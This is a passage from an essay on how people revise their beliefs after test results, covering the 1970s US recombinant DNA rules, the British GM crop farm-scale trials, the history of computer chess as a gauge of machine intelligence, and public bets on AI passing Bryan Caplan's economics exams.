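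Kennedy cited new evidence that bacteria could join foreign DNA by themselves, which made doing it in the laboratory seem less unnatural. Several competing bills in Congress failed over the next year. By 1978 some of the scientists who had called for the 1974 moratorium thought their fears had been exaggerated, and they opposed new legislation. They pointed to more than 250 studies without any sign of harm, and to specialists in infectious disease who thought K-12 could not be turned into a dangerous germ.

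NIH was running the polyoma experiment itself, so its officials may have heard early results before the December 1978 revision. But the advice from Ascot and the shift in leading biologists' views came even earlier. At most, the experiment strengthened a case that NIH had already largely accepted.

The experiment probably had more influence on the next round of rule changes. In 1979 Rowe, who also sat on the advisory committee, was one of two members who proposed relaxing the rules for most work with K-12. He knew the data as well as anyone, but this meant that one person had helped to run the test, interpret it and draft the policy that followed. By then Maxine Singer, an NIH biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. By 1981 some of her fellow organisers wanted to make them voluntary. Fredrickson loosened the rules further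 but kept the committee.

Wright (2016), *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, and a longer book by Wright trace the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. Wright attributes their fall largely to political pressure and the commercial promise of biotechnology, since much of the science remained uncertain throughout. The timing gives her some support, because companies were pressing NIH for exemptions from its ten-litre limit on cultures of recombinant bacteria when the Coalition wrote its letter. But the growing record of harmless experiments was also good evidence, and it would have persuaded many biologists even if no company had been interested.

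In April 1981 Congress received a more detached assessment, *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, from its own Office of Technology Assessment. According to the foreword, thirty members of the House had asked for a study in 1976, when the fears were at their height. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* summarised the report's conclusion that the early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes were mostly unfounded, though the techniques were not "totally without risk". By about 1982 NIH had left most of the remaining supervision to local institutions. Walters estimated that the episode had delayed the research by two or three years at most, and thought the caution had been reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

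Rosenberg and Wright did not change their minds. After the experiment, their side became more worried and NIH became more confident. Plous's readers diverged in much the same way after reading the same account of a breakdown. The critics had never said that healthy mice would reassure them, so staying worried did not break a promise.

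## Genetically modified crops: the British farm trials of 1999 to 2004

Between 1999 and 2003 British farmers grew genetically modified (GM) and ordinary crops side by side so that scientists could compare the wildlife in each. The seed companies agreed to hold back commercial growing while the trials ran, and ministers promised to stop the crops if the trials went badly. That promise made the trials a tripwire, though it was loosely worded. NIH had attached no such promise to the polyoma experiment.

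### Why commercial growing waited

The crops were varieties of beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive a broad-spectrum weedkiller, which kills almost every other plant. A farmer could wait until the crop was well grown and then spray the whole field. English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, feared that this would wipe out the weeds that fed insects and birds. Intensive farming had already halved the populations of some bird species.

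Ministers believed they could not ban the crops in the meantime. In February 1999, five of them wrote to every Labour MP that a moratorium would breach European law, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government delays GM crops* (1999). Ministers instead negotiated a voluntary delay with SCIMAC, an industry group. Its members included biotechnology companies, seed breeders, farm suppliers and the National Farmers' Union, as Tasker reported in *Government approves new GM code* (1999).

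In June 1999 the environment minister, Michael Meacher, told MPs that planting would wait until the trials gave enough evidence for "an authoritative judgment", according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. When he announced a three-year extension of the delay that November, he said, "If there are significant environmental downsides, we will not proceed," as McCarthy (1999) reported in *GM crops*. Nobody specified how much damage would be "significant", or whether a bad result for one crop would stop only that crop or all of them.

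The government's advisers soon objected to the weight that ministers had put on the trials. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, whose members included supporters and opponents of the technology, reported in September 2001 that the trials could not be "the final piece in the jigsaw". Farmers Weekly's *Farm-scale GM trials not enough* (2001) reports that the commission blamed ministers for suggesting they could be, and asked them to consider ethics, economics and strategy too. The government agreed a few months later. From then on, good results would not be enough to approve a crop, though bad results could still block one.

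### Half a field each

The trials were officially called the Farm Scale Evaluations. Les Firbank, the ecologist who coordinated them, and his colleagues published their hypothesis before the results, in *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (2003). They hypothesized that managing the GM varieties would have the same effect on the abundance and diversity of farmland wildlife as managing comparable non-GM varieties.

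Each farmer sowed half a field with a GM crop and the other half with an ordinary variety. They managed the GM half as the manufacturer recommended and the other half in the usual way. Because both halves had similar soil, weather and history, any consistent difference between them probably came from the crop and its weedkiller. The scientists counted weeds, the seeds the weeds shed and the seeds in the soil. They also trapped beetles and other insects, and recorded bees and butterflies.

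Geoff Squire, one of the senior scientists, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that the team calculated it would need 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect above the natural variation between farms. It came close to that for every crop, with 65 fields of beet, 58 of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape and 65 of winter oilseed rape, according to *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape*, a later study that reused the data. Spiked's *GM crop trials* puts the cost of the four years of work at £5.9 million.

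The number of fields mattered because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* recommends reversing the usual assumption in trials of GM crops, so that researchers assume the crops differ and have to show that they are equivalent. The British team kept the usual assumption of no difference but made the experiment large. The team found clear differences for all three spring crops, so there was no argument about whether a failure to find any meant the crops were safe for wildlife.

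The trials compared two ways of killing weeds, because earlier studies on small plots had suggested that the gene added to the crops did little or nothing to wildlife itself, and that any harm would come from the weedkiller it allowed farmers to use. A conventionally bred crop that tolerated the same weedkiller would presumably have given similar results. The trials did not test whether GM food was safe to eat or whether the new genes would spread to other plants.

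### Two results against the crops and one in favour

The scientists analysed the data in secret. Squire writes that neither civil servants nor the heads of the three research institutes knew the outcome in advance, although in early October 2003 The Guardian published what it said were leaked results. The papers on the spring-sown crops appeared in a Royal Society journal on 16 October. The figures below come from a New Scientist article that the campaign site GMWatch reprinted in *GM crops worse for environment* (2003).

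| Crop | Weeds | Seeds shed by weeds | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 1.3 times as many in the ordinary half | 3 times as many in the ordinary half | 40% fewer butterflies with the GM crop |
| Spring oilseed rape | 1.7 times as many in the ordinary half | 5 times as many in the ordinary half | A quarter fewer butterflies around the GM crop |
| Maize | 3 times as many in the GM half | 2.3 times as many in the GM half | No increase in the seeds stored in the soil |

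The timing of the spraying explains most of this. Farmers growing ordinary beet or rape sprayed mainly around sowing, which killed the first weeds, but later weeds survived under the crop and shed seed. On the GM half, a later spray killed those too. Ordinary maize was different because farmers treated it with atrazine and related chemicals, which killed more weeds than the GM system did.

Squire said that if farmers had been growing the crops for ten years, the GM beet and rape would have caused further declines in wildlife, while the GM maize would have increased it. But he noted that these effects were small compared with the differences between types of crop. Margaret Beckett, the cabinet minister responsible, later told Parliament that the best and the worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional.

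### The ban on atrazine

On 3 October 2003, 13 days before the results came out, the European Union decided to phase out the weedkiller atrazine. The maize trials had therefore compared the GM crop with a practice that was about to end. If farmers switched to a milder one, ordinary maize fields would have more weeds, and the GM crop's advantage might shrink or disappear.

*GM trials flawed from outset* (Green Liberal Democrats, 2003) reports that Meacher, who had launched the trials but had since left the government, told a committee of MPs that they had been flawed from the start and that the organisation running them had known a ban on atrazine was coming. His successor, Elliot Morley, replied to similar criticism that the trials had tested the practices of the time, and that the decision to ban atrazine came over a year after the last maize trial (Hansard, 2003). Both points could be true.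 If the ban was foreseeable, the designers could have set aside some fields to test atrazine's likely replacement.

The team had a few such fields by accident. According to a question Meacher asked in Hansard (2003), 17% of the ordinary maize had received no atrazine, which would be about ten fields, far fewer than the 60 or so the team thought it needed. A reanalysis of the trial data in Nature in March 2004 concluded that the ban would probably reduce the GM crop's advantage without removing it. The maize result therefore still deserved some confidence, though less than the other two.

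### The campaigners

Greenpeace opposed the trials from the start. In July 1999 its British director, Peter Melchett, and 27 volunteers cut down about a sixth of a field of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them. Other critics alleged that the trials favoured the industry. GMWatch's *Fixing the farmscale trials*, reprinted from The Ecologist, claimed that farmers were spraying unrealistically late to make the GM crops look better for wildlife.

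In March 2003, after fieldwork on the spring crops had ended but before anyone had seen the results, Friends of the Earth published a critique of the trials' statistics. CORDIS's *New report questions scientific validity of UK GM crop trials* quotes the group's prediction that the trials would "fail to provide any conclusive evidence" about long-term harm. The design could reliably detect a 1.5-fold difference between the two halves of a field, but the group argued that some kinds of wildlife naturally varied much more. The president of the Royal Statistical Society said that many of the concerns were valid but common, and that statisticians had established ways to deal with them. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, another study that reused the data, reports that later checks found the trials had more than enough statistical power.

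After the results came out, Tony Juniper, the director of Friends of the Earth, said the government had to honour its pledge and ban GM crops. Down To Earth's *On trial* reports that his group asked for a ban on GM beet and oilseed rape but criticised the maize trials as unlike real farming. Greenpeace's Charlie Kronick was pleased that trials "designed to show GM in a good light" had gone so badly.

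The campaigners had some logical grounds for accepting two results and rejecting the third. The atrazine problem affected only maize. And if a trial is too weak to detect most harm, or rigged to hide it, any harm it does find is more convincing. But the campaigners' general objections would all have weakened any favourable result and strengthened any unfavourable one.

The results were also evidence against the charge that the organisers had rigged the trials in the industry's favour. Suppose an onlooker thought there was a 50% chance that the charge was true, and gave two bad results out of three a 10% chance if it was true and a 40% chance if it was false. After the results, their belief in the charge should have fallen to 20%. Kronick welcomed the results but repeated the charge, even though they had made it less plausible.

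Greenpeace's argument about maize shows how opponents can keep objecting after their original reason no longer applies. Just before the trial results were published, Greenpeace argued in a briefing, *GM farm scale trials* (2003), that British farmers would end up spraying atrazine on GM maize, as many Americans did, so the trials had made the crop look too good. The ban on atrazine removed that objection but gave opponents a better one, because ordinary maize would no longer be sprayed with it either.

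### The industry and the farmers

In September 2002 two supporters of GM crops, the policy analyst Gregory Conko and the plant geneticist C. S. Prakash, predicted that if activists left the trials alone, Britons would find that the crops had "real environmental benefits". Their article was part of an online debate that GMWatch (2002) reprinted. Their prediction was right for one of the three crops tested.

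CropGen, a group that campaigned for GM farming, concentrated on maize. It declared the GM crop "ready for commercial cultivation", according to Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003). Derek Burke, a former chairman of the government's advisory committee on novel foods, addressed the other two crops directly. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, he said that the lack of weeds caused the harm, not genetic modification, and that farmers could make up for the loss by letting weeds grow at the edges of their fields.

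Burke was right about the cause, and the scientists agreed with him. But his remedy reinterpreted the results, and the trials had not tested whether farmers would leave those weeds alone. Squire doubted that they would, because British farmers had adopted autumn sowing and stronger weedkillers without doing anything comparable to compensate. He was also irritated by 114 scientists who wrote to the prime minister to deplore the anti-GM headlines, and he asked where they had been when protesters publicly abused the trial teams.

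The National Farmers' Union was more restrained, although it belonged to SCIMAC. Its president, Ben Gill, said that it had supported the trials because all the evidence mattered, and that ministers should now decide crop by crop. He pointed out that the results were mainly about wildlife. Beforehand, one farmer who had hosted a trial had said in Farmers Weekly's *Host farmer is impressed by OSRpotential* that if the research favoured the crops, "there will be no doubt that the science is correct", because the scientists cared more for the environment than for the technology. The same reasoning would make an unfavourable result easier to dismiss.

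### The decision and the withdrawal

In January 2004 the government's scientific advisers on releasing GM organisms concluded that growing the beet and rape as in the trials would harm weed populations (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004). They accepted the maize if farmers managed it as in the trials. In FarmingUK's *Soil Association responds to ACRE report*, Melchett, by then policy director of the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, welcomed the advice on beet and rape.

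On 5 March the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the maize comparison invalid and said that the government should permit no commercial planting until scientists had tested the crop again, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Four days later Beckett announced the government's decision. As Hansard (2004) records, Britain would oppose the commercial growing of the beet and rape anywhere in the European Union under the management used in the trials. It would agree in principle to the maize, on two conditions:

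- Farmers must grow it as in the trials, or in some other way that did not harm the environment.
- The companies must monitor how weedkiller use on ordinary maize changed, and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the European permit after October 2006.

The committee complained that the government had not seriously considered its report, and leaked minutes suggested that ministers had decided weeks earlier. The Royal Society then called the MPs' criticisms misleading and asked the MPs to withdraw them (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials*, 2004). The society had a stake in the dispute because its own journal had published the results.

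The maize never reached the market. On 31 March Bayer, the only company with permission to grow it in Britain, withdrew the variety, called Chardon LL. Bayer said, in a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004), that the government still had not specified the conditions in detail, and that another open-ended delay would make a five-year-old variety uneconomic. Bayer also needed approval from the Scottish and Welsh governments, which Friends of the Earth believed were reluctant to give it. The British government no longer expected anyone to grow GM crops in Britain in the foreseeable future.

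### What the trials left out

In its briefing, Greenpeace listed questions that the trials had not addressed, such as food safety, effects on soil, contamination of neighbouring crops and the comparison with organic farming. It ended by saying that it opposed GM because "something could go catastrophically wrong", a concern that counting weeds could not have answered. Supporters also had reasons that the trials did not address. They cared about yields, which the team had not measured directly, and about the benefits of crops that did not yet exist.

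An opponent might reject GM crops if any one of four dangers were real: to farmland wildlife, to people who ate the food, to the soil, or to other plants through the spread of genes. If the opponent gives each danger an independent 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 94%. A trial that ruled out the danger to wildlife would lower this figure only to 88%, while one that proved the danger would raise it to 100%. Such an opponent could honestly treat bad results as decisive and good ones as nearly irrelevant, but should have said so when the trials began in 1999.

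English Nature, by contrast, had asked the question that the trials answered. According to Beckett, its specialist Dr Johnson considered the results valid and agreed that growing the GM maize would be better for the environment. So the body whose fears had prompted the trials accepted the favourable result as well as the unfavourable ones.

### Policy, advocates and the public

The trials changed policy on beet and oilseed rape. These crops had already cleared most of the regulatory hurdles in 1999, and English Nature's request for a delay had at first annoyed Tony Blair, the prime minister. The government wanted to keep the technology available but ended up opposing two of the three crops. The results also gave it evidence it had lacked in 1999, of environmental harm that could justify a ban under international trade rules. The trials had less influence on what happened to the maize. The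 government approved it based on the results, but Bayer then abandoned it for commercial reasons.

There is little sign that any of the advocates changed their minds about GM crops. Meacher told MPs in 1999 that it would be wrong to turn their backs on the technology. He later criticised the trials, but he objected to their design, not their findings. Some people changed their view of the scientists. Squire noticed that fewer of those who contacted him assumed he would lie, and he quotes a New Scientist verdict that the experiment had not been biased. He suspected that there would have been fewer compliments if the GM crops had done well.

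*The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK* judges the trials a success as research and suggests that similar ones could help steer farming in directions society finds more acceptable. The trials' timetable suited research better than politics. The team published its last major results in March 2005, a year after Bayer had given up on Britain. These covered winter oilseed rape, by far the most widely grown of the crops planted between cereals.

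Any effect on the public is harder to detect. The government had held a national debate, "GM Nation?", before the October results, and its organisers reported general unease and little support for early commercial growing. People with no previous interest in the subject were more open-minded, but seemed to become more hostile as they learned more. A Conservative spokesman told Parliament that 90% of the public had opposed GM crops in the debate, though participants were self-selected. Novotny (2004), in *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize*, also cites a MORI poll in which many more people opposed eating GM food than favoured it. None of this shows whether the results changed anyone's mind. Ministers did not expect the favourable result to help them, and the leaked minutes of their discussion about approving the maize described the public as "unlikely to be receptive".

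## Chess as a test of machine intelligence

The British crop trials counted the weeds and insects that people were worried about. Early AI researchers had no such direct way to measure intelligence, so many of them used chess as a proxy. Playing well seemed to take planning, judgement and imagination, and nobody could dispute who had won. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, it had so little else in common with an intelligent person that people disagreed about whether the result was evidence of intelligence.

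### Ten years to a world champion

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints four predictions that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made for the next ten years. The first was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The others concerned mathematics, music and psychology.

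Newell and Simon based the forecast on their theory that people solve problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of options to consider, and that computers could use the same rules. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote a chess program meant to imitate grandmasters. It took more than an hour to make each move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967, when the best program played like a club amateur. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, adding that some people never seem to learn. His chess prediction did come true, but after almost 40 years instead of ten. The winning program relied on a search too large for any grandmaster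 to carry out, so its victory did little to support the theory behind the forecast.

### What Dreyfus wrote

The best-known critic of these predictions was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He was describing the programs of the day. People often say instead that he declared computers incapable of beating even a child at chess, and then lost to a computer. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, tells it roughly this way. The child in the story was a ten-year-old novice who had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960.

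Dreyfus argued that computers played chess poorly because they chose moves differently from people. A good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then "counts out" particular moves. In his view, a digital computer can only count out, which soon becomes unmanageable. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead means considering some 729 million sequences. Dreyfus therefore put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". He wrote that significant progress would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort.

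In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt. According to *MacHack Attack*, Dreyfus threatened the computer's queen, but the program kept checking his king until it could force an exchange of queens, and later checkmated him in the middle of the board. A computing newsletter printed the game with his remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

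Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, challenged his theory by asking whether MacHack counted as significant progress, a term Dreyfus had never defined. If it did, then Dreyfus's method for finding the limits of computers had failed for chess and might fail elsewhere. If it didn't, because the program was not world champion or did not think like a person, then Dreyfus was no longer denying that computers could match ordinary human ability.

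By 1972 Dreyfus had acknowledged the defeat, describing himself as a rank amateur. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the admission "a trifle graceless." Dreyfus added that MacHack had since stopped improving, as his theory implied it would. But he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that digital computers lacked something essential, so a much stronger program was at least slight evidence against him.

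In a footnote to his 1965 paper, Dreyfus observed that programs that searched mechanically had done at least as well as programs that used human-like rules of thumb, wherever the two had been compared. Chess programs later reached the highest level of play through mechanical search, an approach Dreyfus had not expected to get far.

### Levy's bets

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a professor of AI at Stanford, in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy recalls offering to bet him £500 that this would not happen. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet. Papert and another American computer scientist, Edward Kozdrowicki, later joined the bet against Levy, and the total reached £1,250, more than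 the £895 a year Levy was earning.

Levy's bet was a much clearer signpost than Simon's theory or Dreyfus's, with a named player, a deadline and a match under tournament conditions. In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He cited more than two decades without conceptual progress, and doubted that a program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. He thought the idea of an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

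Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977, because no program was good enough. He played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978, against a program called Chess 4.7. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, winning the match 3½–1½. He said afterwards that his 1968 assessment had been correct, but that his opponent was much stronger than he had then thought possible, and that now nothing would surprise him very much.

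Levy, the winner of the bet, had therefore moved towards the losers' view. A win-or-lose signpost would miss this change because it doesn't record how close the result was. The losers left less evidence of what they had learned. In a 1979 letter reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Levy reported that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly and with good sportsmanship and that Kozdrowicki had not paid at all, but this doesn't show what any of them then believed about AI.

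Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984 by beating Cray Blitz, a program running on a supercomputer, and he offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him. In 1986 he published an article called "When will Brute Force Programs beat Kasparov?" The title implies that such a win was only a matter of time, though he had once called the idea science fiction. In December 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, beat Levy 4–0.

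In 1973, David Levy claimed that he could go another ten years beyond his original bet without losing to a computer, and he was right by about a year. His longer forecasts failed because he assumed that a champion program would need new concepts. Faster computers, special-purpose chips and many small improvements were enough.

He had made a similar mistake about endgames. In 1974 he bet a group of programmers $100 that within a year they could not make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly. They paid up, admitting that they had not started. Three years later he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, with the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh as judge, and lost.

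Ken Thompson, an American programmer, had heard Levy's original challenge and thought of a way round it. With so few pieces on the board, a computer could work out every possible position in advance and store the right move in a table. Levy objected that the ending required looking too many moves ahead, but Thompson replied that the program would only have to look up the answer. Such a table would fully satisfy a bet on whether a computer could play the ending, but would be almost no evidence that computers were learning to reason.

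### Deep Blue

In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, said that a computer able to beat the champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible. In May 1997 he lost to Deep Blue, a computer that could examine about 200 million positions a second but could not read books or write plays.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had told his students a year earlier that such a result was many years away. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been "proved wrong", but he still did not think the machine was intelligent, because it could not recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular complaint that it merely searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent,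 and that the firing of a single neuron is as blind as anything in Deep Blue.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar argument in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007). In response to people who said that machines weren't really playing chess, he asked what really playing chess would be. He also argued that Kasparov's brain was a kind of search engine, with excellent ways of avoiding unpromising moves. This second argument is less convincing, because a person who considers perhaps a hundred positions and a machine that considers billions differ importantly in how they choose what to consider.

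McCarthy, who had lost money to Levy, was disappointed by how his side had finally won. In a 1997 article he recalled a Russian colleague's description of chess as the fruit fly of AI, a simple subject for studying general principles. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. He took the amount of computing the machines needed as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

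Dreyfus called Deep Blue's play impressive but distinguished chess from everyday life, where people must first work out what is relevant. The distinction is reasonable, but in 1965 he had counted chess among the tasks that were difficult for machines, as a game that called for a sense of the whole board.

### Hofstadter's changes of mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players". He suggested that they would be generally intelligent, and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

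Hofstadter gave up this view quickly. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in a match it went on to lose, he told the New York Times: "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it didn't. Kasparov was still a deep thinker, he added, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

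After the 1997 match, Hofstadter returned to the subject in an essay for *Virtual Music* (2001), a book about a program by the composer David Cope that imitated famous composers. In the essay, he accepted that brute-force search could produce world-class chess without analogies or flashes of intuition. The program's music disturbed him far more. He feared that if a program could imitate Chopin well enough to move him, then Chopin, or music, or the human mind was shallower than he had believed.

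Douglas Hofstadter remained sceptical of AI for another two decades. In The Economist in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. The answer was October 2016, and he concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

A year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that it was traumatic. He had thought that machines might rival human intelligence in principle, but so far in the future that he need not worry. Then, he said, machines had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, at an increasing pace, including Kasparov's defeat, the game of Go, translation, answers to difficult questions, and poetry. His own account of the mind also depended on loops, in which a system perceives and acts on itself, so he would never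 have expected anything like deep thinking from a network that passes signals in only one direction. He now feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity.

Hofstadter still had criticisms of language models. In The Atlantic that July, he attacked an essay that GPT-4, a newer model, had written in his voice, saying it was nothing like him. But he now included Deep Blue in his list of warnings, although in 1996 he had concluded from it only that chess was easier than he had thought. The language models that changed his mind could discuss poetry, as he had imagined in 1979, but they played much worse chess than Deep Blue.

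### Dropping a signpost or moving the goalposts

Hofstadter was right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue was a champion without general intelligence, which refuted the link he had proposed. It is harder to say what else he should have revised, because the intuition behind his mistake about chess was also his basis for judging which other tasks required a mind.

Suppose a philosopher in 1979 lists tasks that she thinks only a generally intelligent machine could do, with chess at the top. She thinks there is an 80% chance that she is a good judge, meaning she is right about 90% of the tasks, and a 20% chance that she does no better than a coin toss. She should then be 82% confident about each task. If a narrow machine wins at chess, she should cross chess off, lower the probability that she is a good judge to 44%, and lower her confidence about each remaining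 task to 68%. If a narrow machine then masters the second task, her confidence about the rest should fall to 56%.

Someone moves the goalposts when they cross chess off the list and stay 82% confident about the next task. Each step can look reasonable because each machine does lack something. The mistake becomes clear only after several steps, as it did for Hofstadter when he looked back at the whole list in 2023.

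Whether a critic's objection could ever be met also matters. McDermott named abilities that Deep Blue lacked and that anyone could check, such as talking about its own game, while a critic who says only that a machine isn't "really" playing names no ability to check. Someone who objected specifically to brute force should have taken notice in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A critic who objected to narrowness had less reason to be impressed, because AlphaZero could not discuss its games either.

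How a machine reaches a signpost matters a great deal to someone who wants to infer other abilities from a chess title or a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It mattered much less to Levy, who had offered a prize for beating him at chess and lost four games in a row to a computer in 1989.

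## Two bets on AI progress: university exams and the Mathematical Olympiad

University exams and mathematics competitions test a wider range of abilities than chess, because candidates must read questions in ordinary language and justify their answers. In 2022 and early 2023, several writers and researchers bet publicly on how soon AI would do well in these tests. One of the bettors, Paul Christiano, also published how much the result would change his mind, which Levy and his opponents never did.

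### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course, after his colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, which Caplan called "even worse than I expected", as Matthew Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared his reaction to dismissing a chess-playing horse because it won only three games in ten. Caplan agreed that the D was impressive in some sense, but said he couldn't get excited about it for now.

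Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, offered Caplan a bet. Caplan, who had won 24 public bets in a row, accepted. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies are grossly oversold, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "a mass hysteria". A reader replied that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

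The terms were unusually complete:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI has one attempt at each exam, and Caplan marks it like a student's.
- Barnett wins if the AI gets at least an A- on five of the six. The stake is $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
- Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may throw out an unfair exam and substitute an older one. If he throws out more than four, the bet is off.

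Caplan was therefore the judge of his own bet, subject to appeal.

### An A after three months

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Barnett gave it the same exam. He tried to copy Caplan's strict marking and scored it 66 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A. Caplan marked a different set of GPT-4 answers, collected by one of his readers, and gave them 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in his class.

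GPT-4's answers were erratic across the two tests. On a question about credit markets and education, it answered "true" for Barnett, who gave it full marks, and "false" for Caplan, who gave it 4 out of 10. Both times it failed a question about whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, which needed only basic supply and demand.

Caplan first suspected that his January post, which included the questions and model answers, was in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it was not. He then tried an exam from a new course, and GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the top score. "This is the real deal," Caplan (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, comparing himself to doubting Thomas.

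He had already admitted his mistake. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He said he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of the six exams had an even chance of an A, the chance of at least five A's would be 7 in 64, or 11%, so he should have begun about 89% sure of winning. He now gave himself 10–15%, and only through luck. This is a fall of about 75 percentage points in three months. (The 89% is probably somewhat high, because an AI that does well on one exam is likely to do well on the others. It also relies on expectations that Caplan described only after he had seen the result.)

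He did not concede the bet, which was reasonable, since one A is not five.

### Exams and the economy

Caplan quickly changed his mind about what AI can do, but he seems to have changed it much less about how AI will affect the world. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan wrote in July 2023 that Barnett "seems likely to beat me", and then bet against him again. Caplan will pay $2,000 if gross world product rises more than 30% above its previous peak in any single year before 2043. Otherwise Barnett will pay $500. Both sums grow with the American stock market. The bet makes sense for Caplan only if he puts the chance of such growth below 20%.

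He argued mainly that politics would limit growth, because people can wait a decade for building permits no matter how good their software is. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, though a rise of only 30% would lose him the bet. He also quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it, which he had used in January to explain why he doubted that AI would pass his exams.

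Caplan later bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 to $1,000 that the world economy will neither quadruple nor halve from its 2024 size by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan wrote that AI will be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (April 2026), he accepted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but still scoffed at the idea that it could cause human extinction.

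Passing an exam is weak evidence about building permits, and Caplan has long argued that education mostly signals ability to employers instead of teaching useful skills, so he can fairly treat the two questions separately. But he had taken the D as a sign that AI enthusiasts in general were picking their best examples, so the A should have made him trust them somewhat more on other subjects. Nobody can tell whether it did, because before GPT-4 took his exam he had published no probability for explosive growth to compare with the 20%.

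The exam bet can run until 2029, but Barnett's position is strong. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned seven grades in the A range and one B+ on law exams. An AI that got A's at that rate on Caplan's midterms would give Barnett about an 83% chance of winning, and GPT-4 had already earned the top score on one of them in 2023.

### Christiano's published updates

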